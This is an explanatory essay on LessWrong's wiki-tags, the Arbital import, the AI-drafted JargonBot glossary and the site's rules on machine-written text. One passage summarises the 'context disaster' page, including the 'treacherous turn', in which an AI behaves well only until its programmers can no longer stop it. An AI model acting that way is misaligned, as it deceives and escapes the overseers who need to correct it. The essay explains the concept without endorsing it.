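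Renaming a tag can also mislead readers, because old posts keep their old vocabulary. AI researchers on the site used to discuss "optimisation daemons" and now discuss "inner alignment", the problem of ensuring that a trained AI system pursues the goal it was trained for. The team member who sketched the original design worried that a reader would be puzzled to find the new label on a post that never used the phrase. The team member suggested making a new wiki-tag that explained the connection and linked to the old one. For small changes, such as from "Forecasting" to "Predictions", renaming would be enough.

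### The tagging drive of 2020

A tag is of little use for finding old posts on a subject if most of them don't have it. In July 2020 LessWrong had 81 posts on anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence, but nobody had posted about it for four months. Someone newly interested in anthropics would have seen nothing about it on the front page.

Ruby asked for volunteers on 28 July in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, hoping to build a small community of people "who maintain the ontology of LessWrong's library", meaning its system of categories. The goal was to put at least one tag on every post with more than 25 karma. A progress bar on the front page counted 4,735 such posts at one point in the drive. The bar was full after three weeks, and the team announced the result on 22 August. The team promised the most active volunteers a printed five-book set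 of LessWrong posts.

The threshold was a compromise. An upvote on the old site had been worth 1 point, but most long-standing users' ordinary votes were now worth 2, and their strong votes were worth more. One team member would have preferred a threshold of about 50 karma for recent posts, roughly equivalent to 25 for old ones. The same person once considered raising the cutoff for all posts to 40.

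Demski's *PSA*, published two days into the drive, gave jargon as one reason to help. It said that people found LessWrong hard to read because of its special terms and long chains of assumed knowledge, and that tags were "an easy way to disambiguate jargon". Demski also appealed to self-interest by pointing out that anyone who wanted to promote an idea could write its description before someone else did. This was a good way to recruit volunteers, but it meant that the person defining a term might also be the one most eager to promote it.

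One commenter suggested letting GPT do the tagging. The team discussed the idea for 15 minutes and thought it might work, but a staff member had reservations about giving GPT "any control over the ontology of the AI Alignment space". The team tried it anyway, and GPT-3 suggested a tag called "Robotic Autonomy".

The drive achieved nearly complete coverage, but its progress bar could not measure accuracy. It counted a post as done once the post had one tag, even if another tag fit better. One volunteer noticed this and tried to find every suitable tag for each post, expecting that nobody would come back to it later. Most posts ended up with several tags.

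### What the staff can decide

LessWrong's users do most of the tagging, but the staff have the last word on almost everything:

- They decide which tags exist and what their descriptions should be.
- They settle disputes over which posts belong under a tag, and can override the votes, for instance when they split a tag in two.
- They can merge and delete tags.
- They control the grades and the list of "flags" that mark pages in need of work, although any user can put a flag on a page.

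In practice, staff have often asked for opinions first. Gyrodiot offered to put the "Fiction" tag on every chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A staff member said no, and for consistency Gyrodiot removed the tag from the later chapters of two other serials. Some of those chapters then rose to the top of the list of untagged posts, where volunteers would keep coming across them. After more discussion, participants in the thread settled on tagging every chapter. Gyrodiot restored the tags and added them to the Harry Potter chapters, and the staff member apologised for the wasted work.

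In the same thread, a staff member described the team as "currently the final arbiters" but encouraged users to argue with its decisions, and hoped to let a larger group of moderators assign grades. Under LessWrong's guidance, the team still makes final decisions and moderators assign grades.

Most of the other 2020 rules also formally remain in place. Any user can create a tag, staff review it, and relevance votes determine which posts carry it. The main changes are to grading and voting. The "Featured" grade is gone, and since February 2025 readers can "like" a page but can no longer vote on individual edits, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains.

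It is less clear how actively anyone applies the rules. Habryka said in 2025 that the wiki-tag system had "a bunch of issues" and had not been a priority for quite a while. The documentation also shows some neglect. The grading page still lists discussion pages for tags as "coming soon", but by late 2025 tags such as LessWrong's *Site Meta* already had them.

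## Who maintains the pages, and what did the 2025 Arbital import change?

In February 2025 the LessWrong team imported the public pages of Arbital, an explanation website that had closed in 2017, and rebuilt the wiki-tags, partly modeling them on Arbital. This was the biggest change to the pages since the 2020 import. Arbital had failed mainly because too few people were willing to write for it, and the LessWrong wiki had also been short of writers since 2009.

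### What Arbital was

Yudkowsky pitched the idea around the summer of 2014 to Alexei Andreev, who looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found "a huge graveyard of projects" and said no. He agreed the following January, after failing to think of a better startup idea. Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) frankly describes the next three years.

The plan for Arbital was to build a better Wikipedia and then move on to debates, ratings and karma. Each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a course for each reader, based on what they already knew. Yudkowsky designed the features, and Andreev, who wrote the code, often joked that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. Yudkowsky's description of the whole scheme was 55 pages long.

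Arbital's main subject was AI safety, but the founders doubted that a site on that subject written mostly by one author would win wide acceptance, so in 2016 they concentrated on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Almost nobody wanted to write these, though plenty of people wanted to read them. At the peak, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages a week for perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day. Investors put in $300,000 that August. The team then tried hosting debates in which readers could assign probabilities to claims. Andreev burned out early in 2017, and the two colleagues who had joined in 2016 left. A final version, a blogging platform for mathematicians, petered out by the end of the year, and the software went to MIRI.

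In the comments, someone whom the team had asked to write mathematics pages explained why they never really did. On the question site Math StackExchange, they knew exactly what puzzled the asker and were thanked quickly. On Arbital, they would have had to pick a topic, imagine a general reader and fit their explanation between other people's pages, which they had not checked. Another commenter pointed out that Wikipedia exists despite having many of the same drawbacks. One suggested answer was that Wikipedia needs only a small number of people with unusual motives, whom Arbital never found. Andreev concluded that most people would not do the extra work of building detailed arguments together, "especially if their name isn't attached to it".

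### What LessWrong took over

By 2025 nobody could open an Arbital account or log in to an old one, and the pages loaded slowly or not at all. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment-related subjects. The entire old LessWrong wiki, which the community wrote over eleven years, was roughly as long, at 266,000 words.

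Several features came with the text:

- A *lens* is an alternative version of a page, which readers see as a tab and can link to directly.
- A *like* on a page or lens has the weight of the user's strong vote. Likes are public and add nothing to anyone's karma.
- A *custom summary* replaces the page's first paragraph in the hover preview. If a page has several summaries, the preview shows them as titled tabs.
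- A *red link* leads to a page that does not exist yet. On Arbital, writers used red links to tell readers that a concept still needed an explanation.
- Any user can now create a wiki-only page. Until then, nearly all such pages had come from the old wiki.

The import only partly preserved the personalised course, which had been central to Arbital. Imported pages keep their reading paths and lists of prerequisites, but editors cannot add these to new pages.

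Likes set the order of pages on the Concepts page, the site's index of wiki-tags. Each page is ranked by the highest score among its versions. Suppose page A's main text has a score of 30, a lens on page A has 50, and page B's main text has 40. Page A comes first because of its lens, even though more readers (or readers with stronger votes) liked page B's main text than page A's. A page can therefore rank high because of one well-liked version, even if its other versions have low scores.

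Some readers objected to the word "lens". One found it disorienting because, in technical use, it suggested a different view of the same material, whereas these tabs can hold entirely different texts. Others proposed "version" or "perspective". Readers also disagreed about what a lens was for. One assumed that it gave a particular person's opinionated view, and another that it served a particular audience, such as machine-learning programmers or professors of decision theory. The team described lenses as "Opinionated tabs!"

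### Whose edits should a page accept?

A commenter who defended lenses said the central problem of any wiki that people care about is that they resist changes to pages they wrote. The commenter often felt able to write a much better Wikipedia page on a familiar subject, but whoever wrote the existing page would probably be attached to it and argue for undoing the changes. With lenses, someone can write a rival version and leave the old one intact. Each version has its own tab, and likes determine the order of the tabs, so a better version can eventually replace the original.

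Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist known for long web pages revised over many years, had suggested a different arrangement in *Proposal: Hybridizing Forums/Wikis* (2024). Each wiki page would begin with a consensus entry that anyone could edit but that could not simply push a minority opinion. Signed entries would follow, which only their authors could edit and could use to criticise the consensus, collect links or think aloud. Gwern thought this would suit LessWrong, where people write for personal reasons and get little reward for working on an anonymous summary.

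Gwern also gave a good reason to be wary of lenses. People who tire of Wikipedia's demand for consensus keep founding wikis where everyone can have their own version, and Gwern knew of none, Arbital included, that had really succeeded. Editors are too scarce to maintain parallel versions, and people soon abandon the pages they write. Gwern's scheme had a common entry meant to avoid this. Most people would ordinarily edit that entry and write a signed one only when they had something contentious to add.

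Habryka worried about how to divide up the subject. He thought video game wikis flourish because a game's developers have already split it into levels, enemies and attack patterns, while people who keep personal wikis invent their own divisions. Gwern replied that a signed entry would not need a consensus entry above it. For example, the alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout could keep a page called "Reward is not the optimization target", a slogan about which goals training does and doesn't give an AI. If the phrase became accepted jargon, someone could copy the page into a consensus entry for everyone to edit.

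That copying would mark the point at which the community adopted one person's term, and lenses have no equivalent step. Readers of Gwern's version could tell which text was meant to represent LessWrong's view and which gave its author's. On a LessWrong page, however, the leading tab is the one with the most support, and it may still be one person's opinion.

### "Context disaster"

The team set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to good imported pages, especially those in a single author's voice. This is reasonable, because piecemeal changes by strangers could easily spoil an essay. But these essays now share an index and layout with pages that anyone may revise, so a newcomer looking up a term could mistake one author's view from about a decade ago for the community's agreed definition.

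A good example is *context disaster*, which covers cases in which an AI behaves well while it is weak enough for its programmers to correct, and then causes harm once it is smarter. Tests of the weak version are good evidence about that version, but they don't guarantee how a smarter one will behave. Suppose programmers build an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this best by making people happy. Later, with the same goal, it learns to build things out of single molecules, and the most efficient way to produce smiles becomes filling the galaxies with tiny smiley faces.

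The 2025 announcement explains "context disaster" with a newer word, "misgeneralization", which the page does not use. The page still has a footnote requesting suggestions for better terminology. Nobody seems to have checked the text closely since the move. The philosopher John Danaher's name is spelled two ways, and "alignment_difficulty" appears mid-sentence with its underscore.

"Misgeneralization", the newer word, isn't a perfect substitute. The page also covers the "treacherous turn", in which an AI knows that its aims differ from its programmers' and behaves well only until they can no longer stop it. It is debatable whether "misgeneralization" describes such a plan. Still, readers who know only the newer word have little reason to open a page called "Context disaster", and those who learn the older term there may find that other researchers don't recognise it. A custom summary giving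 both names would fix most of this without changing the author's text.

### Why so few people edit

In June 2021 the team let readers vote on each wiki edit and counted the votes towards the editor's karma, in response to an old complaint that edits earned none. By 2025 the team had given up on the idea, admitting that it "didn't quite work out". Pablo Stafforini, who ran the EA Forum's wiki, had also expected votes on edits to help there but saw no sign that they had. The lack of karma was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

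Nathan Young (2023) asked users, *What wiki-editing features would make you use the LessWrong wiki more?* Young quoted Vladimir Nesov, who had described "near-absent editor engagement" and suspected that missing features were to blame, because editors could not easily protect their work from later changes. Some answers supported this. One person wanted a quick way to undo someone else's edit, and others asked for links in double square brackets and automatic lists of the pages that link to a given page.

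Many of the other answers had little to do with editing tools. Several people said the wiki was hard to find. One user hardly ever read the explanations. To learn about calibration (how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right), this user would look for a high-karma post whose author was clearly responsible for all of it. Another didn't know what the wiki was for, or why important topics shouldn't go on Wikipedia. Someone who had created a page in the early days recalled that a developer disliked it and that the discussion left them "feeling pretty unwelcome". Another user reported a milder version of this.

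One contributor had made a number of pages and found it a slog because nobody else helped. In response to the idea of karma or thank-you pages for editors, this person wrote, "I don't want thanks, I want colleagues." These views come from people who cared enough about the wiki to answer, so they can't show why everyone else stays away, but they suggest that better software would solve only part of the problem.

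Young also turned a wiki page into a wish list and invited people to edit it, even if that led to an edit war. Young's *Improving the LessWrong Wiki* asked for karma on every page and for comments beside the text, as in Google Docs. The likes added in 2025, and the reactions that readers can attach to particular passages, come fairly close to both.

Since 2020, volunteers have had a dashboard that lists pages by the kind of work they need and opens them one after another for editing. The history of the old Concepts page on LessWrong shows how much could still depend on one person. During some "Christmas wiki editing", probably in 2022, an editor added 26 AI tags to the page by hand, including "Deceptive Alignment" and "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgements). The editor left out more than 20 others because they had few posts or seemed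 less important strategically. The omitted tags included "Distributional Shifts", although that is the usual machine-learning name for the change of barrels in "Context disaster".

The new Concepts page replaced this sort of selection with likes, and a reader soon complained that heavily used tags such as "Rationality Quotes" were far down the list. Someone replied that most of the likes so far came from two people who had gone through the pages and hadn't thought "Rationality Quotes" deserved a boost, and that having many posts should not by itself earn a tag a high place. That policy is defensible, but at that point the ranking mostly reflected two people's taste. Only administrators could sort pages into categories.

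The wiki's page about itself gives a small sample of editing activity. Ruby changed a few characters of its one-sentence description in November 2020. The next text edit in the history on the AI Alignment Forum is also Ruby's, from 15 February 2025, five days before the Arbital announcement. People kept applying the tag to posts during the four years between. This fits what users told Young, that tagging continued while writing almost stopped, though a one-sentence page may not need much editing.

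### Does anyone read the pages?

The best figures come from the EA Forum's wiki. In a comment on *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun*, someone from that forum mentioned how much code the forum shares with LessWrong. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021) examined whether Stafforini's grants to work on the wiki were well spent.

The tag pages had 68,627 views in the year to October 2021, averaging 77 seconds each. Sempere put the total reading time at 1,016 hours, but multiplying views by average length gives about 1,470, and the forum's staff separately estimated 1,800. These figures imply that readers collectively spent roughly 20 to 35 hours a week on the wiki, the same range as Stafforini spent writing it. Sempere thought that much reading didn't justify the time spent writing, since Stafforini was probably more experienced than most of the readers, but still judged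 the wiki worth funding for what it might become.

Editing was even more concentrated. Among people who had signed up for a festival meant to attract new editors, Stafforini had made 2,142 edits, the researcher Michael Aird 734, and the next most active person 49. The top two accounted for about nine tenths of the total. Most of the articles were still stubs, but Aird found the wiki useful and often sent its articles to newcomers.

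LessWrong's wiki may well have more readers than this. The old wiki got about 2,000 page views a day in 2020. At that rate it would get about 730,000 a year, more than ten times the EA Forum's figure, although many of those visitors may have left immediately. Max Daniel, who recommended one of Stafforini's grants, listed the LessWrong wiki and Arbital among similar projects that seemed to "provide only limited value", but he gave no figures and acknowledged that some of them might be ambiguous successes.

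A poll of EA Forum users in January 2022 adds little evidence. In *Do you use the EA Wiki?*, Young (2022) posted "Yes" and "No" as separate comments for people to vote on. "Yes" scored 19 points and "No" scored 11, but these are sums of weighted votes, not counts of people, and anyone who never opened the discussion could not vote. A third comment, in which someone asked whether the wiki was what you got by clicking on a tag, scored 22.

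## How does the automatic glossary work, and who answers for its definitions?

In late 2024 the LessWrong team began using a language model to draft definitions, a job the wiki had never had enough volunteers for. Raymond Arnold, a member of the team, announced the feature in *JargonBot Beta Test* (2024). Each automatic glossary explains the terms in a single post, whereas a wiki-tag explains a concept once for the whole site. Readers can see a definition without leaving the sentence they are reading, which is roughly what members had been requesting since 2009.

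### From draft to definition

At launch, the process started whenever an author with at least 100 karma saved a draft. LessWrong's software sent the text to Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, with instructions to do three things:

1. Find terms that readers might not know.
2. Draft an explanation of each term.
3. Guess which terms were useful enough to include.

The results took 40 to 60 seconds. The author then saw a shortlist of terms that were probably worth defining, and could open a second list of weaker candidates. The author could approve, rewrite or ignore each definition. Authors could also edit the prompt (the instructions to the model) to get a style they preferred, but reloading the page erased their changes.

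The team tried to keep obvious words off the shortlist, because pointless definitions annoy authors and readers. The second list let authors restore good terms the system had rejected. By default the system did not explain "Bayesian", for example, although a newcomer might want to look it up. One commenter asked how the software could choose terms when readers know different things. Arnold hoped that a later version would adjust to the reader. It might then define "ReLU", a simple function in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero, for someone new to machine learning but not for an expert.

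Readers see an approved term in slightly grey text the first time it appears in a post. Resting the pointer on it opens the definition, and clicking keeps the definition open. A label gives its origin as "AI generated", "Human generated" or "AI and human edited". Readers can also choose to see more:

| View | What the reader sees | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Approved terms, marked at their first appearance | Automatic |
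| Highlight all | Approved terms, marked at every appearance | Click the glossary at the top right, or use a keyboard shortcut |
| All terms | Approved and unapproved terms | Switch on "show all terms", or use a second shortcut |

The last option came with a warning that it would "Enable AI slop that the author doesn't necessarily endorse". "Slop" is a common insult for bland or careless machine-written text.

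Some readers found the grey text distracting. The announcement had a heading about "Curating technical posts", with "Curating" in grey, and one reader kept mistaking that ordinary word for a special term. Another said the article looked a bit like Swiss cheese on a bright screen. Arnold posted mock-ups that left the words black and put a small circle after them, which the second reader liked much better. Some team members wanted the terms to stand out as much as links, while others would have been content if readers barely noticed them.

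### The problem with private drafts

A commenter on the announcement wanted glossary generation to be optional, because authors might share a draft with only a few people, might not trust AI companies, or might be writing about ideas that could help someone build more dangerous AI. Arnold agreed and switched off automatic generation for drafts. An apology for "shipping this without thinking through that case" was added to the announcement.

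The change solved the privacy problem, but the design relied on generating definitions while the author was still writing. When a reader asked why LessWrong didn't wait until a post was public to generate them, Arnold explained that authors ought to check the definitions before anyone else saw them, and that few would come back to do it after publishing. Generating them earlier would have them ready for a quick check before the author pressed "publish". Arnold expected any extra effort to "dramatically reduce" how often authors bothered.

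A revised version of the announcement mentions a "Generate Terms" button. With a button, authors decide whether to send a draft to Claude, but they have to remember the feature exists, press the button and wait up to a minute. Arnold's team had tried to speed up generation but thought it would still take at least 20 seconds.

### Why one second matters

Some of Arnold's colleagues were not very interested in the glossary. When they met an unfamiliar word in a dense post, they asked a chatbot what it meant, and that worked well enough for them. Arnold replied that there is "a pretty big difference" between an action that takes five to ten seconds and one that takes less than a second.

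Looking up 20 unfamiliar terms in a post would take two or three minutes with a chatbot and at most 20 seconds with hover previews, a modest saving. More importantly, few readers will interrupt themselves 20 times to question a chatbot. The rest will skip some of the words or give up on the post. Arnold wanted to glance at a definition, get a rough sense of the term and go straight back to the sentence.

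Looking things up slowly can have advantages too. In another LessWrong discussion, a fairly new user thought it had been good to spend their early days following links, because it kept them learning instead of commenting. A hover preview probably makes it easier to finish a post, though readers may learn a subject better by following links.

Arnold also hoped the glossary would let LessWrong feature more difficult posts by making them easier for moderators and subscribers to understand. Easy posts get more readers, so moderators are more likely to curate them. When a technical post seemed especially important, Arnold needed five to ten hours to understand it well enough to write a proper curation notice. The team also felt it could send only a limited number of difficult posts to the curation mailing list, since most subscribers wouldn't get much out of them.

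In a later discussion, Arnold gave a more ambitious reason, which was to help more people enter unfamiliar fields by starting from whichever post seemed relevant and filling in the basics as they went. Arnold thought people would need to learn quickly to help with urgent problems in time. One example was a colleague who had casually decided to learn about the technical problems of compute governance, which means controlling AI development through the computing power it needs.

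The announcement gave no test results to support these hopes. Arnold also saw a danger in such quick lookups, because a definition that arrives in under a second becomes part of the reader's thinking before they have had much chance to doubt it. The labels on the definitions made this less worrying. Arnold was more concerned about tools that suggest a writer's next words.

### When an accurate definition is no help

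The announcement demonstrated the glossary on an excerpt from a post about infra-Bayesian physicalism, one of the most technical subjects on the site. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should reason when none of the hypotheses it can consider is exactly true. Arnold had not yet checked the first definition with Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's creators, and warned readers that it might be wrong.

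One commenter complained that the definition of *ultracontribution*, "a mathematical object representing uncertainty over probability", described what the thing was for but not what it was. A fuller explanation would begin with a *contribution*. Roughly, this assigns a number to each possible outcome, as a probability distribution does, except that the numbers may add up to less than 1. For a coin toss, it might give 0.5 to heads and 0.3 to tails. An ultracontribution is a set of contributions that meets certain mathematical conditions.

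Claude's draft is true but incomplete. It might be enough for someone who wants to finish reading the paragraph, but it would not help anyone follow a proof, because it doesn't mention that an ultracontribution is a set. Arnold thought of telling the model to include an equation whenever a post defined a term mathematically. Someone else suggested letting readers choose whether to see "the vibes" alone or with a definition.

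A second commenter found the entry for *Bayesian reinforcement learning* "hilariously redundant". According to the draft, the method "combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning to handle uncertainty in decision-making". This adds little to the name, so it helps neither readers who know the two component terms nor those who don't.

A more useful entry would explain both halves. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In the Bayesian version, it also assigns probabilities to different theories of how its surroundings work, and updates those probabilities as it sees what happens.

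The draft's next sentence contains a small mistake, which the commenter didn't mention. It says Bayesian reinforcement learning is part of the "standard model" of an ideal agent, "alongside AIXI". AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every theory a computer program could express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The draft's wording suggests that AIXI is separate from Bayesian reinforcement learning, but according to the post, Bayesian reinforcement learning is the standard model and AIXI is a specific form of it.

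Accuracy and usefulness therefore need separate checks. The definition of "ultracontribution" is accurate but leaves out the main fact. The first sentence about Bayesian reinforcement learning is also accurate but gives the reader almost no information. The second adds new information, but it is slightly wrong. An author skimming a shortlist would probably notice an outright falsehood, but experts are less likely to notice an uninformative definition because they already know what it leaves out.

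Arnold suggested judging a definition by whether it was accurate, whether it helped with a complex post, and whether it read like "soulless slop". If a definition was accurate and helpful but read badly, Arnold would hide it by default but keep it easy to find for people who wanted to learn. As an example, Arnold generated a glossary for a post on bargaining in game theory. The definitions were less clear and less lively than Arnold wanted, but still much better than none.

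These samples came from a 2024 model. Current models are far more capable, so the samples are poor evidence of what the feature would produce today. Arnold had expected models to improve and was designing for what they would be able to do six months later. But better models worried Arnold more in one respect, because readers can easily spot bad writing but could miss a subtle error in a well-written definition, which would be especially embarrassing on a site about AI alignment.

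### Does anyone mean what the definition says?

Richard Kennaway, a LessWrong member, raised a more basic objection than the quality of the definitions, writing that "An AI's words are news from nowhere". When a person defines a term, readers can ask that person what they meant and why they believe it, and a poor answer hurts that person's reputation. Kennaway argued that nobody answers for a language model's definition in this way.

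Arnold replied that the LessWrong team, and Arnold in particular, was responsible. Another commenter held the author responsible for definitions the author had approved, and Arnold for the rest. Kennaway objected that the team might answer for the feature in general, but was not "standing behind each individual statement" and would get involved only after something had gone badly wrong.

Arnold then separated several questions that "responsibility" can cover. If a reader reports a mistake in an unapproved definition, the author can deal with it or leave it to the site's administrators. If the whole feature is doing harm, people should complain to Arnold or to Oliver Habryka, who has the final say on what the site offers. Arnold's answer to the question of who literally meant the words was "No one (or, some random alien mind)".

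Arnold and Kennaway agreed that nobody had meant anything by an unapproved definition, but only Kennaway thought this mattered much. It was Kennaway's main reason for disliking machine-written text, ahead of its poor quality. Another participant distinguished between taking responsibility for whatever text the feature showed, which the team did, and endorsing that text, which it didn't.

The author's approval matters more for newly coined terms than for standard ones. "ReLU" has a standard meaning that anyone can check in a textbook, so a correct definition is equally good whoever or whatever wrote it. A term that an author has just coined means what the author intends it to mean. A model can only infer that from the post, and if the post is unclear, the model may invent a neat meaning that the author never had in mind. By approving the definition of a new term, the author not only catches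 mistakes but also confirms the intended meaning to readers.

An author's approval can answer Kennaway's objection only if the author has read the definition carefully. The "AI generated" label shows where the definition came from, but not how carefully the author checked it. One commenter said the glossary would be useful if authors made sure they agreed with every definition they allowed, but would have preferred definitions written by the authors themselves, because an author's choice of words can hint at intuitions and related views that a paraphrase loses.

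Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* proposes a stricter standard for text written by large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind Claude and other chatbots. It requires people to improve such text before posting it, unless they are posting it as a sample of what a model writes. An author who approved a definition unchanged would not have met that standard, even if the definition was correct.

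Someone who helps moderate the site defended a lower standard for glossaries. The moderators reject new users' essays that look like raw LLM output, but this person argued that defining a commonly used term takes no insight or originality and is closer to using a search engine. The argument works well for established terms but is weaker for "ultracontribution", which only a small number of specialists use.

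Another critic asked how anyone could hold Arnold to account. Arnold replied that the few people who ran the site paid attention, listened to arguments and might lose the community's confidence if they ignored good ones. The critic didn't particularly object to running a website that way but said it was "definitely not" what being held accountable means. This seems right, at least if accountability requires a penalty that the person cannot decline. Arnold's promise to listen was worth something, but readers had no way to enforce it.

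### Definitions that the author never approved

The option to show all terms works even on posts whose authors have approved nothing, so readers can see machine-written definitions of an author's terms on the author's own post without the author knowing. Kennaway did not want this done to any author's post, on LessWrong or elsewhere, "without their knowledge or consent".

Arnold had included the option because authors might not approve enough terms for readers with intermediate knowledge, but was unsure about it and asked authors how they felt about readers being able to turn on the "hidden slop".

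The best argument for the option is that readers can already paste a post into a chatbot and ask for definitions, and no author can prevent it. Kennaway accepted this and had no wish to stop them, but thought the glossary was different because people who open a chatbot know what they are doing. If explanations pop up among the author's own words, readers may not realise that the author had nothing to do with them, and a discreet label might not be enough to make that clear.

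The switch and its warning largely deal with that risk, because readers see unapproved definitions only after turning them on and reading that the author may not endorse them. Readers could still forget the warning after an hour or two, but they are unlikely to be badly misled about where the text came from.

Only the reader sees the warning, so it doesn't address consent. An author who objects to machine-written commentary still has it on their page. Letting authors switch the option off for their own posts would solve this, though readers who want the help would lose it there. The launch announcement lists no such setting. An author is also unlikely to correct a definition they don't know exists. Another commenter thought readers should be able to report bad definitions, at least those the author hadn't approved, but the announcement describes no way to do so.

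Kennaway also wanted to avoid reading anything that AI "had a hand in". Habryka thought this was no longer a coherent request, guessing that most new LessWrong posts already involved some help from AI, if only to check facts or suggest edits. LessWrong has since had to decide which kinds of help readers should know about.

### LessWrong's rules on machine-written text

The site's first general policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), banned AI-written text from people's first submissions. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical AI-assistant style. They could also put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, if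 the post made sense without it.

This standard would make approving a glossary fairly slow. Checking twenty definitions of 30 words each, or 600 words in total, would take at least 12 minutes. Arnold had hoped to give authors a shortlist they could approve "without much overhead".

The 2025 policy also has a section, still in force, addressed to AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with some independence. An agent may help write a post if a person puts substantial thought into it and vouches for the result. The only exception is that an agent may post without a human partner if it has information that is not widely known and has good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

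The rest of the policy changed in 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the requirement to avoid an AI's typical style had in practice amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. The new policy instead defines what counts as "LLM output":

| How the text came about | LLM output? |
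|---|---|
| A model wrote all of it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model substantially edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model lightly edited it | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | No |
| Computer code | No |

Authors must put LLM output in a special block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Software scores how much the rest of each post resembles a model's writing and automatically rejects the post if the score is too high. The new policy lowers the score that triggers rejection and ends the exemption for established users.

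The reasoning is close to Kennaway's. It draws on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which argues that readers care about the mind behind the words as well as the words. The announcement gives the example of a reader who asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, and the author admits that they didn't write the sentence and aren't very confident of it. Even a model's edits can cause this problem by adding qualifications or swapping words.

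Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of Nanda's own popular posts. Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose and then edits the result. Instead of the blocks, Nanda proposed a statement that the author stands by the post as much as if they had written every word. Habryka said he basically didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even high-karma users got it wrong too often. But he considered tidying up dictation a different matter, and all four posts Nanda listed had scored zero on the site's detector. Authors who have used more help than the rules allow can ask the team for an exception before they publish.

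One commenter objected that the rules label the wrong thing. The commenter cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had written the sentences, and suggested flagging any fact from a model that nobody had checked independently. This is a strong point for glossaries, because a person could write a definition in their own words based on a model's mistaken account of a term, and it would need no label.

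The labels have had mixed success. LessWrong sets the text of an LLM block in a slightly different font, with the model's name at the top. The announcement included such a block, and several readers could not tell where the block ended. One nearly complained that the post broke its own rules, then noticed that the machine-written part was in a block. Gwern had tried a similar font change for editorial notes on his website and often failed to notice it himself. A member of the team replied that readers were meant to be able to find the source if they were curious, not to be constantly aware of it.

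These complaints support Kennaway's doubts about discreet labels. But the glossary's definitions appear in separate boxes, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for the next paragraph of the post.

### The glossary since its launch

LessWrong does not seem to have published figures on how many authors have used the glossary, how many definitions they approved or how often readers opened them. Some time after the launch, Arnold wrote that the first version wasn't "quite right yet" and hoped to fix parts of it soon.

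It is also unclear whether the glossary feature still exists. The 2026 announcement of a new post editor describes its menus, automatic saving and interactive widgets but doesn't mention the glossary. Older posts and drafts stay in the previous editor, so the glossary could still work for them even if it isn't available for new posts.

Authors can also get definitions through the new editor, by sharing a draft's editing link with an AI agent that can add text, leave comments or suggest changes. An author could ask the agent to define the difficult terms in an LLM block at the end of the post. The agent can open the draft only if the author shares the link, so this avoids the mistake of the 2024 launch. But it would produce an ordinary list of definitions, without the one-second lookup that was Arnold's main reason for building the glossary.

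The 2026 rules don't specify how they apply to automatic glossaries. By their definition, a glossary entry that Claude drafted is LLM output, even if the author has rewritten it. Readers can already see this from the entry's label, so showing the entry in a hover preview seems to fit the purpose of the rules. If the author copied the entry into the body of the post, it would need a block.

Under the new policy, LessWrong authors must label a definition that a model wrote, but not a term that it coined. In the comments on the policy, one user worried that a model might suggest the best name for an idea during a conversation, and that the author would then have to label the name every time it appeared. The team answered that the rule against borrowing a model's language covers whole phrases, not "specific terms" or useful ways of dividing up a subject.

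## Do the same words mean different things to different people?

A definition is of limited use if other people use the word for something else. Complaints about this tend to run together three faults that do different kinds of damage:

- When one word has several meanings, two people can argue without disagreeing, or agree without noticing that they have different things in mind.
- When several words share a meaning, someone who searches for one of them misses what people wrote under the others. "Context disaster" and "misgeneralization" come close to this.
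- When a word's meaning drifts, readers of an old post may give the word its new meaning. Wiki-tags also drift, because people apply them without reading the descriptions.

### Three kinds of Bayesian

LessWrong's jargon list openly gives several meanings for one of the community's favourite words. "Bayesian" can refer to:

1. a theory of probability in which people update their own estimates as evidence comes in, unlike the frequentist theory, which treats a probability as the average result of endlessly repeating an experiment;
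2. probabilistic reasoning in general;
3. good reasoning in general.

"Bayesian" can describe someone who reasons well, someone who reasons with probabilities, or someone who accepts the theory that the word originally named. A frequentist statistician who runs careful drug trials fits the first two senses but rejects the theory. A newcomer who reads that somebody made "a very Bayesian point" therefore can't tell whether the point involved any mathematics.

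Context often makes the meaning clear, and the list at least warns people. But people may still give merely sensible advice some of the authority of the mathematics. Bayes' theorem is proven, but that doesn't show that everything members call Bayesian is good reasoning.

Members have complained about loose words for years. The posts on LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page include a 2012 plea to "Avoid inflationary use of terms" and a 2024 question about what to say now that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is too vague. The post with the most karma is Raymond Arnold's "'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'". In a "slow" takeoff, AI transforms the world gradually, but the change might start earlier than in a sudden takeoff and so arrive sooner.

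The page also lists a 2018 survey of the community's jargon. Nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that measures how consistently alignment researchers use their terms. The evidence comes from complaints about individual words, which can show how inconsistent usage arises but not how common it is.

### Corrigibility began with more than one meaning

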